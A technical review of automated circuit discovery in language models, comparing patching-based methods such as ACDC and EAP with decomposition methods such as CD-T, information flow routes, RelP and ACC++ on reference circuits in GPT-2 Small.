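# Decomposition-based and patching-based circuit discovery: how far they agree and what they cost

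## What is circuit discovery, and which circuits serve as the reference?

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal components. It starts from one behaviour of a trained network, such as completing a certain kind of sentence with the right name, and looks for the small part of the network, called a circuit, that produces it. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments, and since 2023 several groups have automated the search. Most automated methods build on activation patching, in which the researcher overwrites an internal value of the network with its value on another input and measures how the output changes. Decomposition and relevance methods instead split the activations of an unmodified run into contributions. Researchers have tested how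 far the two approaches agree, and how much computing time each needs, mostly on small models and on a handful of behaviours whose circuits had already been worked out by hand.

### The model as a graph

Most of these tests use GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 117 million parameters, a small number by present standards. Like other large language models, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every later component reads from it and adds its output to it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

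Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It gives more weight, or "attends" more, to positions whose keys better match the query. The head then sums the values by weight, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP works at a single position, so it can use information from earlier tokens only if heads have moved it there. The model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

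Every component adds its output to the same stream, so each component's input is the sum of the earlier outputs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use this to define a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later one. They count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, which has 156 heads and MLPs, partly because each head counts three times as a destination, once each for its query, key and value. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose as the part of the model that produces one behaviour. They can treat a head as a single node or as a separate node at each token position, and the second choice makes the graph many times larger.

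### Patching one sentence

The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". The paper's main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. GPT-2 Small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

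Patching needs a second prompt that differs from the first in the detail of interest, and the two together are called a contrastive pair. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, swaps the subject of the last clause, which turns the sentence above into "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is then "John", and the logit difference, still computed as Mary minus John, becomes negative. The experimenter runs the model on the altered prompt and stores all the activations, then runs it on the original prompt and records the logit difference. A third run uses the original prompt again but replaces the activation of one component, say head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero), with the stored one. Everything downstream is recomputed as usual. If the logit difference falls sharply, head 9.9 was carrying information that distinguishes the two prompts. If it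 hardly changes, either the head carries nothing relevant or another part of the network can fill the same role.

Nanda's example patches in the opposite direction, inserting an activation from the original prompt into a run on the altered one and measuring how much of the right answer this restores. The two directions can give different results. If two heads can each supply the answer alone, corrupting one changes little, while restoring either one is enough to recover the answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one is enough to lose the answer, while restoring only one changes little.

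The altered prompt also determines what the experiment measures. Swapping the subject cancels out everything the two sentences share, including whatever makes the model expect a name. Wang and colleagues instead use sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. In *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the altered prompt largely defines the task.

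Patching one head tests that head, but testing a whole circuit requires removing the information in everything outside it, which is called ablation. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of reference prompts, which preserves only what is constant across those prompts. Resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input, which amounts to activation patching everything outside the circuit at once. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the typical activation as an offset, and they used means over their three-name sentences. Means over the IOI sentences themselves would not have worked, because a name repeats in every one of them and the average would have preserved that information. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker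 and colleagues (2023) prefer resampling because, they argue, zeros and means both push the network into states that real inputs do not produce.

The share of the task score that survives is the circuit's faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the task score, such as the average logit difference. *C* is the circuit with everything else ablated, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Mueller and colleagues chose this form because it gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. Scores can fall outside this range. For example, a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

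The choice of baseline in the formula can noticeably change a circuit's score. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.10, which is 0.46 below the model's 3.56. They report this as 87% of the model's performance, which amounts to using a baseline of zero. If they had ablated with the swapped-subject prompt, the fully ablated model would have had a logit difference of about −3.56, and a circuit with the same logit difference of 3.10 would have scored about 94%.

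### ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG

Testing every edge by hand is impractical in a graph with more than 32,000 of them, so Conmy and colleagues automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery). The user supplies a set of prompts, an altered version of each, and a threshold τ. ACDC starts with the complete graph and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node, it provisionally removes the incoming edges one at a time, by feeding the node the value that the edge had on the altered prompt, and runs the model. It then measures how far the prediction has moved from that of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than τ, ACDC leaves it out permanently. Otherwise, it restores the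 edge. The edges that remain after the last node are the circuit, and a larger τ leaves fewer of them.

ACDC's search is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders an edge it has deleted. Each decision therefore depends on the ones before it, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the search order changed their results. The search is also slow because each edge it tests requires another forward pass, or complete run of the model.

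Gradients avoid that cost. Nanda's attribution patching treats a patch as a small change and the model as roughly linear around the current run, so that calculus can predict the effect without the patch itself. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges, under the name edge attribution patching (EAP). In the notation of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, the score of the edge from node *u* to node *v* is

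$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ is the output of *u* on the original prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the altered prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v* on the original prompt. The loss can be the task score with its sign reversed. The first factor is the change that a patch would make to the activation, and the second is how steeply the loss responds to a small change at that point. Their product is the first-order Taylor estimate of what patching the edge would do. One forward pass on each prompt yields all the activations, and one backward pass yields all the gradients, so three passes score every edge in the model for a given pair. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top *k*.

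A linear estimate is inaccurate where the metric responds nonlinearly to a patch, and it fails completely where the gradient is zero. With KL divergence, for example, every edge would score zero, because before any patch the model's prediction is compared with itself and the divergence is at its minimum. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with an average over several points on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings (five in their experiments). An edge whose influence appears only partway along that line then gets a nonzero score, so KL divergence becomes usable.

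All three methods count as patching-based in this comparison. EAP is included because it estimates the effects of patches, though it doesn't perform them, and it needs the same contrastive pairs as ACDC. On a task with a model small enough to patch every edge directly, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP's scores and the true patching effects (R² = 0.27).

### Three circuits found by hand

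Judging an automated method requires a known circuit to compare its results with. Three such circuits have become standard, for IOI, a greater-than comparison, and completing Python docstrings. Conmy and colleagues and Syed and colleagues used all three. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also used them to test its decomposition method, CD-T.

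Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backwards from the output, using a refinement of patching they call path patching. Ordinary patching of a head affects everything downstream of it, whereas path patching changes the head's output only along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the logits. The other heads are frozen at their original values, so the experimenter measures one connection at a time. Wang and colleagues looked first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the names in the sentence. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. The table gives the role of each class in the sentence about Mary and John.

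| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record which token came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name repeats |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
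| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The circuit locates the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. The evidence for some of these roles is strong. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through the weights of a name mover, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. For other roles they had only guesses, such as that the negative name movers make the prediction less confident, which would limit the model's loss when it is wrong. The backup heads were a surprise. Ablating all three name movers reduced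 the logit difference by only 5%, because these other heads took over.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) identifies the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. The score is the probability of the valid years minus the probability of the invalid ones, and the model averages 81.7%. In the altered prompts the start year ends in 01, so components that favour years after the start year now favour almost all years. Path patching, working back from the logits, identified the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1). Two of these heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit. In the greater-than circuit, all seven heads attend to the start year and carry it to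 the end of the sentence, and the MLPs do the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years above the start year, while MLP 11 favours roughly the first fifty of them. When the rest of the model runs on the 01 sentences, the circuit keeps 89.5% of the original score.

A method that scores only attention heads, as CD-T does in Hsu and colleagues' experiments, can recover the heads that deliver the year but gives no information about the components that compare it.

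The docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak found in 2023, comes from a different and much smaller model, a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on natural language and Python code. Each prompt contains a Python function with its arguments named in the first line and a docstring that describes them one by one. The model has to supply the next argument name. In Conmy and colleagues' example, the function's arguments include *state*, *size* and *shape* in that order, and the docstring has already covered *state* and *size*, so the correct answer is *shape*. The altered prompts use random argument names.

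Heimersheim and Janiak patched the residual stream position by position to find where the relevant information is after each layer, and then patched single heads to find the ones that move it. Their circuit has eight heads. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 copy the answer from the function's first line to the end of the prompt, much as the name movers do in IOI. They depend on head 1.4 to select the right argument. Head 1.4 acts as an induction head in the docstring and picks up the last argument described there (*size*). In the function's first line, heads 1.4 and 2.0 pass information about each argument to the next one, so that *shape* holds information about *size*. Of the four supporting heads, 0.5 mostly re-encodes the current token, 0.2 seems to serve the induction step, 0.4 supplies information about position, and 1.2 slightly reduces attention to the wrong names.

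### What agreement with a manual circuit measures

Researchers found all three circuits through patching experiments. They also looked at attention patterns and the weights of individual heads, but mostly to work out what a head does after patching had identified it. Agreement with a manual circuit is therefore partly agreement with patching. If a decomposition method leaves out a head that the manual circuit includes, the comparison alone cannot show whether the method is wrong or patching with that particular altered prompt overstated the head's importance.

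The backup name movers are the clearest example. They were included in the circuit because of what they do after an ablation, and a method that analyses one ordinary run has much less evidence of that. Their number is also a matter of convention, since Wang and colleagues write that they "arbitrarily" kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and weren't in any other class.

The circuits also have gaps that their discoverers knew about. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLPs in IOI, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would hurt the circuit much more than the model, or the reverse. Removing some of these sets left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. It may also contain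 more than the behaviour requires, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, reproduced the model's score about as well as all 26 heads did. The docstring reference does worse. When Conmy and colleagues ran its edge-by-edge version, it had a logit difference of −1.6, against 0.48 for the full model, so on average the reference circuit scored a wrong name above the correct one.

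Edges are a less reliable reference than heads. Wang and colleagues drew arrows between classes of heads, and Conmy and colleagues had to convert those arrows into a list of individual edges. They connected every head in one class to every head in the next and added all the links between these heads and the MLPs, which gave 1,041 edges for IOI. Similar steps gave 262 for greater-than and 37 for docstrings. They warn that such lists probably include superfluous edges and miss more important ones. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that the IOI circuit is defined by edges but was originally tested by ablating whole nodes.

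A task may not have a single right circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a simple copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the tokens were, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed in their edges, even between repeated runs under the same conditions. Yet the edges specific to one token-frequency range also worked on the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They did not test IOI, but if the same holds there, a method could miss much of the manual circuit and still find a valid one.

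A circuit can also overlap heavily with a reference circuit without reproducing the model's behaviour well. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both share most of their nodes with reference circuits, but that on several tasks the EAP circuits reproduce the model's behaviour less well than the EAP-IG circuits. They concluded that measuring overlap can't replace testing faithfulness.

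## How do decomposition and relevance methods score a component?

Decomposition and relevance methods try to get the information that patching provides from the arithmetic of runs that have already taken place. The outputs of the heads and MLPs add up in the residual stream, so their contributions to it are easy to separate. This becomes harder when a later component applies a nonlinear function to that sum. Suppose a component multiplies two quantities, and an earlier head supplied half of each. A quarter of the product then comes from that head alone, a quarter comes from the rest of the network alone, and the remaining half depends on both. Nothing in the network determines how to divide that half, so a method has to adopt a convention. CD-T, information flow routes, relevance patching and ACC++ use different conventions, which affects the kinds of component they can detect.

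### CD-T splits every activation in two

In 2018, Murdoch, Liu and Yu devised contextual decomposition to measure how much a word or phrase contributed to a prediction by an LSTM, an older kind of language network. Hsu and colleagues extended the method to transformers (CD-T) and used it to score attention heads.

The method writes an activation as *x* = β + γ, where the relevant part, β, stems from one chosen component, the source, and the irrelevant part, γ, is the rest. For each kind of operation in the network, a rule turns the β and γ of the input into a β and γ of the output, which add up to the activation the network computed. Applying these rules one after another carries the split from the source to any later component, the target. In general, only terms that depend on β alone count as relevant, and all other terms, including those that mix β and γ, go to γ.

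A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, which raises no difficulty, and adds a bias *b*, which belongs to neither part. CD-T shares the bias in proportion to size, separately for each entry of the vector:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|}\,b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|}\,b$$

Suppose the relevant part contributes 3 to some entry, the irrelevant part contributes 1, and the bias is 2. The relevant part then gets three quarters of the bias, so the contributions become 4.5 and 1.5. They keep their three-to-one ratio and add up to 6, the entry's value in the real network.

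The path from one head to a later one usually runs through MLPs, so CD-T needs a rule for their nonlinear functions even when it scores only heads. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, an earlier version of the work, give the rule for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma)\big)$$

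The relevant part of a ReLU's output is the average of the output from β alone and the change in output from adding β to γ. With β = 3 and γ = −1, the first value is 3 and the second is 2, so the average is 2.5. The same calculation for γ gives −0.5, and the two parts sum to 2, which is the ReLU of the full input. This rule is looser than the general principle because the second value also depends on γ.

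Attention is harder, since the queries, keys and values all depend on the input. CD-T splits all three with the linear rule and then combines only their relevant parts:

$$\beta_{\text{score}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^{\top}\,\beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \beta_{\text{weights}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}}), \qquad \beta_{\text{out}} = \beta_{\text{weights}}\,\beta_{\text{value}}$$

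Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and softmax turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. At every step, γ is the true value minus β.

In a simple example of CD-T, an attention head has one-dimensional vectors and can attend to two positions. The query is 2, as are the key and value at the first position, and half of each is relevant, meaning that it came from the source. The key and value at the second position are 0. The full attention scores are 4 and 0, so the first position gets a weight of 0.982 and the head outputs 0.982 × 2 = 1.964. The relevant parts alone give scores of 1 and 0, a weight of 0.731, and an output of 0.731 × 1 = 0.731. CD-T therefore attributes 37% of the output to the source, even though the source supplied half of the query, key and value.

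The rule has a stranger consequence when the source has affected only the values. Suppose a head writes at "Mary", and a later head reads from there at the last of the example sentence's 14 tokens. The query at the last token has no relevant part, so every relevant score is 0, and the softmax of 14 zeros gives each token a weight of 1/14. By the published equations, the later head's relevant output is then 1/14 of the relevant value, whether the head attends to "Mary" or ignores it. The rule also doesn't count effects that run through the query alone as relevant, because a relevant query multiplied by an unaffected key is a mixed term and goes to γ. S-inhibition heads are thought to influence the name movers in IOI this way. Hsu and colleagues still recover most of the S-inhibition heads, presumably because their output also reaches the name movers by other routes, such as the value at the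 last token.

The earlier version of CD-T did not have these problems because it treated the attention weights as fixed numbers and split only the values. Hsu and colleagues found this easier to implement and reliable enough. In the two-position example, the relevant output would be 0.982, half of the total. However, this method gives a source no credit for changing where a later head attends.

### CD-T's starting point, score and search

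The split has to begin somewhere. For a source head *s* on input *x*, CD-T takes the head's activation minus its average over a set of reference prompts as the relevant part, and the average itself as the irrelevant part:

$$\beta_s = a_x(s) - \mu(s), \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s)$$

Subtracting a component's average output over reference prompts plays the same role as mean ablation does in patching, and the result depends on the choice of prompts in the same way. If a duplicate-token head writes 2.0 on IOI sentences and 0.2 on sentences with three different names, its relevant part is 1.8 against the three-name average, but zero against the average over the IOI sentences.

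CD-T doesn't need a matching altered prompt for each original one, but Hsu and colleagues still used altered versions of the tasks that someone had to design, even though they describe the method as needing no manually crafted examples. They averaged over the three-name sentences of Wang and colleagues for IOI, the prompts with random argument names that Heimersheim and Janiak had prepared for docstrings, and 100 sentences with impossible completions for greater-than.

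Once the split has reached the target, CD-T needs a single number. If the target is the model's output, Hsu and colleagues say that it is usually appropriate to compute the task score on the relevant part. For IOI this would be the relevant part of Mary's logit minus that of John's, so the sign shows whether the source helps or hurts. An internal target has no task score, and for a set *T* of such targets they compare sizes instead:

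$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t\in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If β is (3, −1) and γ is (1, 1), the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If β is (−3, 1), the ratio is still 2, although the source's contribution to the target now points in the opposite direction. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it an advantage, because an unsigned score can detect heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

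CD-T also expresses each score relative to the average in its layer, because scores tend to have different magnitudes in different layers. Where β and γ have opposite signs in an entry, the calculation can become unstable, so CD-T replaces one with their sum and sets the other to zero. For example, a relevant 5 and an irrelevant −2 would become 3 and 0, which no longer shows that they had opposite signs.

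CD-T searches backwards from the output, first computing the relevance of every head to it. The highest-scoring heads join the circuit and become the targets of the next round, in which CD-T scores the heads upstream of them. In the main comparison with the manual circuits, the cutoff ranged from the 90th to the 99th percentile. The score covers every route from a head to its target, direct or indirect, whereas path patching isolates chosen connections.

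Each decomposition takes about as much compute as one forward pass, or a little less if the program stores the activations that come before the source. In GPT-2 Small, the first round takes 144 decompositions per prompt, one for each head, and Hsu and colleagues used 25 prompts to find the IOI circuit. If they score each head separately at each of 14 token positions, the number rises to 2,016 per prompt. CD-T therefore needs many passes rather than a single one. In the earlier version, Hsu and colleagues claimed a more modest advantage, that CD-T needs one pass per source where path patching needs two.

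After each round of scoring, CD-T refines the circuit by ordinary ablation. It removes one head at a time from the circuit it has collected, runs the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and checks the task score, repeating this until no removal helps. The search ends when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or when a further round brings no improvement. One sweep over a circuit of 26 heads takes 26 runs. The decomposition involves no intervention, but the full algorithm does, and some of its success in finding working circuits could come from these ablation tests. The earlier version had no refinement step. It kept a fixed number of heads at each level (six in the reported experiment) and continued until it ran out of layers.

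CD-T's refinement step can also conflict with its score. In the pseudocode, CD-T drops a head whenever the circuit does better without it, which would tend to remove the negative name movers that the unsigned ratio had selected. In the text, Hsu and colleagues instead describe removing the heads with the smallest impact, and add that some experiments needed no pruning. Any claim about negative heads in the final circuits depends on which version they used.

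### Information flow routes trace the largest terms of each sum

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid most of these complications by never looking further than one step. Their method, IFR for short, treats the state of each token after each attention or MLP block as a node. Every node is a sum of vectors, and each vector arrives along an edge from a node directly below. The importance of an edge depends on how close its vector lies to the sum:

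$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

Let $z_1 = (3, 1)$ and $z_2 = (1, 0)$, so their sum $y$ is $(4, 1)$, which has $\ell_1$ length 5. The $\ell_1$ distance from $z_1$ to $y$ is 1, so its proximity is $5 - 1 = 4$. The distance from $z_2$ to $y$ is 4, so its proximity is $5 - 4 = 1$. The importances are therefore 0.8 and 0.2.

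When all the vectors point roughly the same way, as here, the formula divides the sum according to their size. When they conflict, some can score zero. For example, if the sum is (4, 1), a vector of (−1, 0) scores zero because its distance from the sum is 6, which is more than the sum's own length. A vector of (9, 2) is also 6 away and scores zero, although it points almost exactly in the direction of the sum and some other vector must be cancelling about half of it. The graph therefore omits opposing contributions and sometimes the contributions they oppose.

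The formula also doesn't depend on a specified task. It uses only the vector that the network computed, with no logit difference or preferred answer. A head can therefore count as important because it helps the network predict that a name comes next, even if it has no influence on which name. Ferrando and Voita regard this as a strength, since it lets them study any prediction on any text. To isolate what is specific to a task, they also apply the method to contrastive prompts and compare how often each head appears in the two sets of graphs, which is an optional step after scoring.

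For an MLP block the sum has two terms, the MLP's output and the residual stream that bypasses it. An attention block has many more. Ferrando and Voita split the output of each head into one vector per attended token:

$$\text{Attn}^h = \sum_{j} \alpha^h_{j}\, f^h(x_j)$$

The vector $f^h(x_j)$ is what head *h* would copy from token *j* at full attention, and $\alpha^h_j$ is the attention weight that the head gave to that token. To make $f^h$ linear, these methods treat the attention weights and part of layer normalisation as constants. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation before the vector enters a block. IFR fixes the standard deviation at its observed value.

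At the last of 14 tokens in GPT-2 Small, an attention block has 12 × 14 = 168 such terms plus the residual stream, so an equal share would be about 0.006. Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.03, about five times that share, to find the heads involved in IOI. They removed the terms below the threshold, rescaled the rest, and then added up the terms that connect the same two tokens through different heads. MLPs pass the threshold more easily than heads because IFR doesn't break an MLP's output into smaller terms. Ferrando and Voita could have set a separate threshold for MLPs but did not try one.

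The search starts at the top of the last token's residual stream. IFR keeps each incoming edge whose importance is above the threshold, moves to the nodes at the other end of those edges, and repeats until it reaches the input. A head counts as active if IFR keeps at least one of its terms. In the example with importances of 0.8 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.3 would keep the first edge and drop the second, along with everything reachable only through it.

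IFR does not multiply importances along a route. Three consecutive edges of importance 0.05 all pass a threshold of 0.04, although their product is about 0.0001. Ferrando and Voita took the proximity measure from ALTI, an earlier method that carries attributions through the whole model, but they borrowed only its one-step formula. The edges in an IFR graph therefore matter to their immediate destinations, but not necessarily to the prediction.

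Because IFR fixes the attention weights, it has no term for the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers' attention in IOI. An S-inhibition head can enter the graph only if the vector it adds at the last token is a noticeable part of that token's residual stream. But IFR needs only one ordinary forward pass. Ferrando and Voita also point out that backup heads, which take over after an ablation, can't distort the result because IFR doesn't ablate anything.

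### RelP replaces the gradient with a coefficient

Relevance patching (RelP) stays much closer to patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, start from Nanda's attribution patching and replace only the gradient. For a component *n*, the score is

$$ \text{RelP}(n) = (n' - n)^{\top}\, \rho(n)$$

where *n* now also stands for the component's activation on the original prompt, and *n′* is its activation on the altered one. The factor ρ is a propagation coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain the decisions of image classifiers.

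LRP starts with the output and passes it back through the network as "relevance", which it distributes among the inputs of each layer. The relevance of an activation is the activation times its coefficient. The rules for computing the coefficients are meant to keep the total relevance the same in every layer, a property called conservation. Using ordinary gradients as the coefficients often violates it. For example, GPT-2's MLPs use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies its input *x* by Φ(*x*), the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. At *x* = 1 the output is 0.841 but the gradient is 1.083, so the activation times the gradient exceeds the whole output. LRP instead treats Φ(*x*) as a constant, which makes the coefficient 0.841 and preserves the total.

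Now suppose that a patch changes the activation from 1 to 0. GELU's output falls from 0.841 to 0, a change of −0.841. Attribution patching predicts −1 × 1.083 = −1.083, while RelP predicts −1 × 0.841 = −0.841, which is the true value. The reason is geometric. A gradient follows the tangent to the curve at the current point, whereas the coefficient is the slope of the straight line from the current point to the origin. A patch to zero ends exactly on that line, but other patches don't:

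| Patch from 1 to | True change | Predicted by gradient | Predicted by coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.841 |
| −1 | −1.000 | −2.167 | −1.683 |
| 0.9 | −0.107 | −0.108 | −0.084 |
| 2 | 1.113 | 1.083 | 0.841 |

The gradient is necessarily more accurate for a small patch, and it is also more accurate for the patch to 2. The coefficient is more accurate when a patch moves the activation to zero or beyond. It also works where the gradient vanishes. GELU is flat near *x* = −0.75, so attribution patching predicts no effect for any patch from there, but a patch to 0 raises the output by 0.17, which the coefficient again predicts correctly. The case for RelP therefore depends on what patches do in real models as well as on the formula. In real models, RelP's scores follow the true effects on MLP outputs much better than gradients do.

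RelP treats layer normalisation similarly, fixing the standard deviation as IFR does. The effect is easiest to see in a vector with two entries, which layer normalisation always turns into 1 and −1, ignoring its learned scale and bias. If a patch changes (3, −3) to (−3, 3), the normalised first entry falls from 1 to −1. The gradient is zero, because no small change to the input alters the output, so attribution patching predicts no effect. With the standard deviation fixed at 3, the prediction is −6/3 = −2, which is correct. In a vector with hundreds of entries, the gradient misses only the part of the change that lies along the vector, but this part can be large in the residual stream.

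RelP keeps the ordinary gradient for linear layers. Some newer models also contain gates, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient and adding the results counts the output twice. If the quantities are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but each quantity times its gradient is also 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both results so they add up to 6. Of the models Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, the Qwen2 models and Gemma 2 needed this rule, but GPT-2 and Pythia did not. Unlike attribution patching, RelP requires the user to choose a set of rules for each kind of model.

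Attention has the same double counting, since its output is the product of weights and values. LRP has a rule for attention that treats the weights as constants, as IFR does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this rule but did not use it in their experiments. In the version of RelP they tested, gradients still flow through the attention weights, so a head that only changes where a later head attends can still receive a score. For GPT-2, this version amounts to attribution patching with different derivatives for GELU and layer normalisation. Leaving out the attention rule also means that conservation doesn't hold for the network as a whole.

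RelP uses two forward passes and one backward pass to give every component a signed score on one pair of prompts. It has no search procedure of its own, so the user averages the scores over pairs and keeps the components above a threshold. Like attribution patching, RelP needs contrastive pairs, because the first factor in its formula is the difference between the two runs. For IOI, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs in which the subject and the indirect object swap places. They leave tasks without a known counterfactual input to future work.

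### ACC++ traces what makes a head attend

IFR fixes the attention weights and follows what the heads copy. ACC++ does roughly the reverse, taking a head that attends strongly from one token to another and searching for the upstream components responsible for that attention (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*). ACC stands for attention-causal communication, the name Franco and Crovella gave an earlier version of the method in 2025.

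Before the softmax, the attention score between the attending token *d* and the attended token *s* is a product of their residual streams and a matrix Ω, which combines the head's query and key weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate channels:

$$x_d^{\top}\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^{\top} u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k^{\top} x_s)$$

Each channel *k* pairs a direction $u_k$ in the attending token with a direction $v_k$ in the attended one, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. The channel adds to the score when both tokens have a nonzero projection onto their directions. Since $x_d$ is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the score is exactly a sum of terms, one for each pair of component and channel. Franco and colleagues call these terms candidate signals. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small has 64 channels and 118 components before it (108 heads,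 9 MLPs and the embedding), which makes about 7,500 candidates. A second set swaps the roles of the tokens and covers what earlier components wrote at the attended token and its competitors.

Some models add biases to the queries and keys, and some rotate them according to the token's position. ACC++ moves both effects into the token vectors, so one decomposition per head is enough for all positions.

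The exact split ends at the softmax, because each token's attention weight depends on the scores of all the earlier tokens. Suppose a name mover can attend only to "Mary" or "John", and three candidate components contribute to its scores. A adds 2 to Mary's score, B adds 2 to both, and C subtracts 1 from John's. The total scores are 4 for Mary and 1 for John, which gives Mary a weight of 0.953. B has no effect on the weights because it raises both scores equally, while C increases Mary's weight by lowering John's score, as an S-inhibition head does. Judging the components by Mary's score alone would wrongly make A and B equally important and C irrelevant.

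ACC++ handles this with integrated gradients, the averaging technique that EAP-IG also uses. It scales all the scores up together from zero, where attention is equal for all tokens, to their true values, and averages each candidate's influence on the weight in question along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\,\Big(c_{is} - \sum_j c_{ij}\, p_j(t)\Big)\, dt$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of candidate *i* to the score of token *j*, after the usual division by the square root of the key length. $p_j(t)$ is the attention that token *j* receives when all scores are scaled to a fraction *t* of their true size. In the example, A gets 0.302, B gets 0 and C gets 0.151. These add up to 0.453, the difference between Mary's actual weight and an equal share of 0.5. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral in 64 steps.

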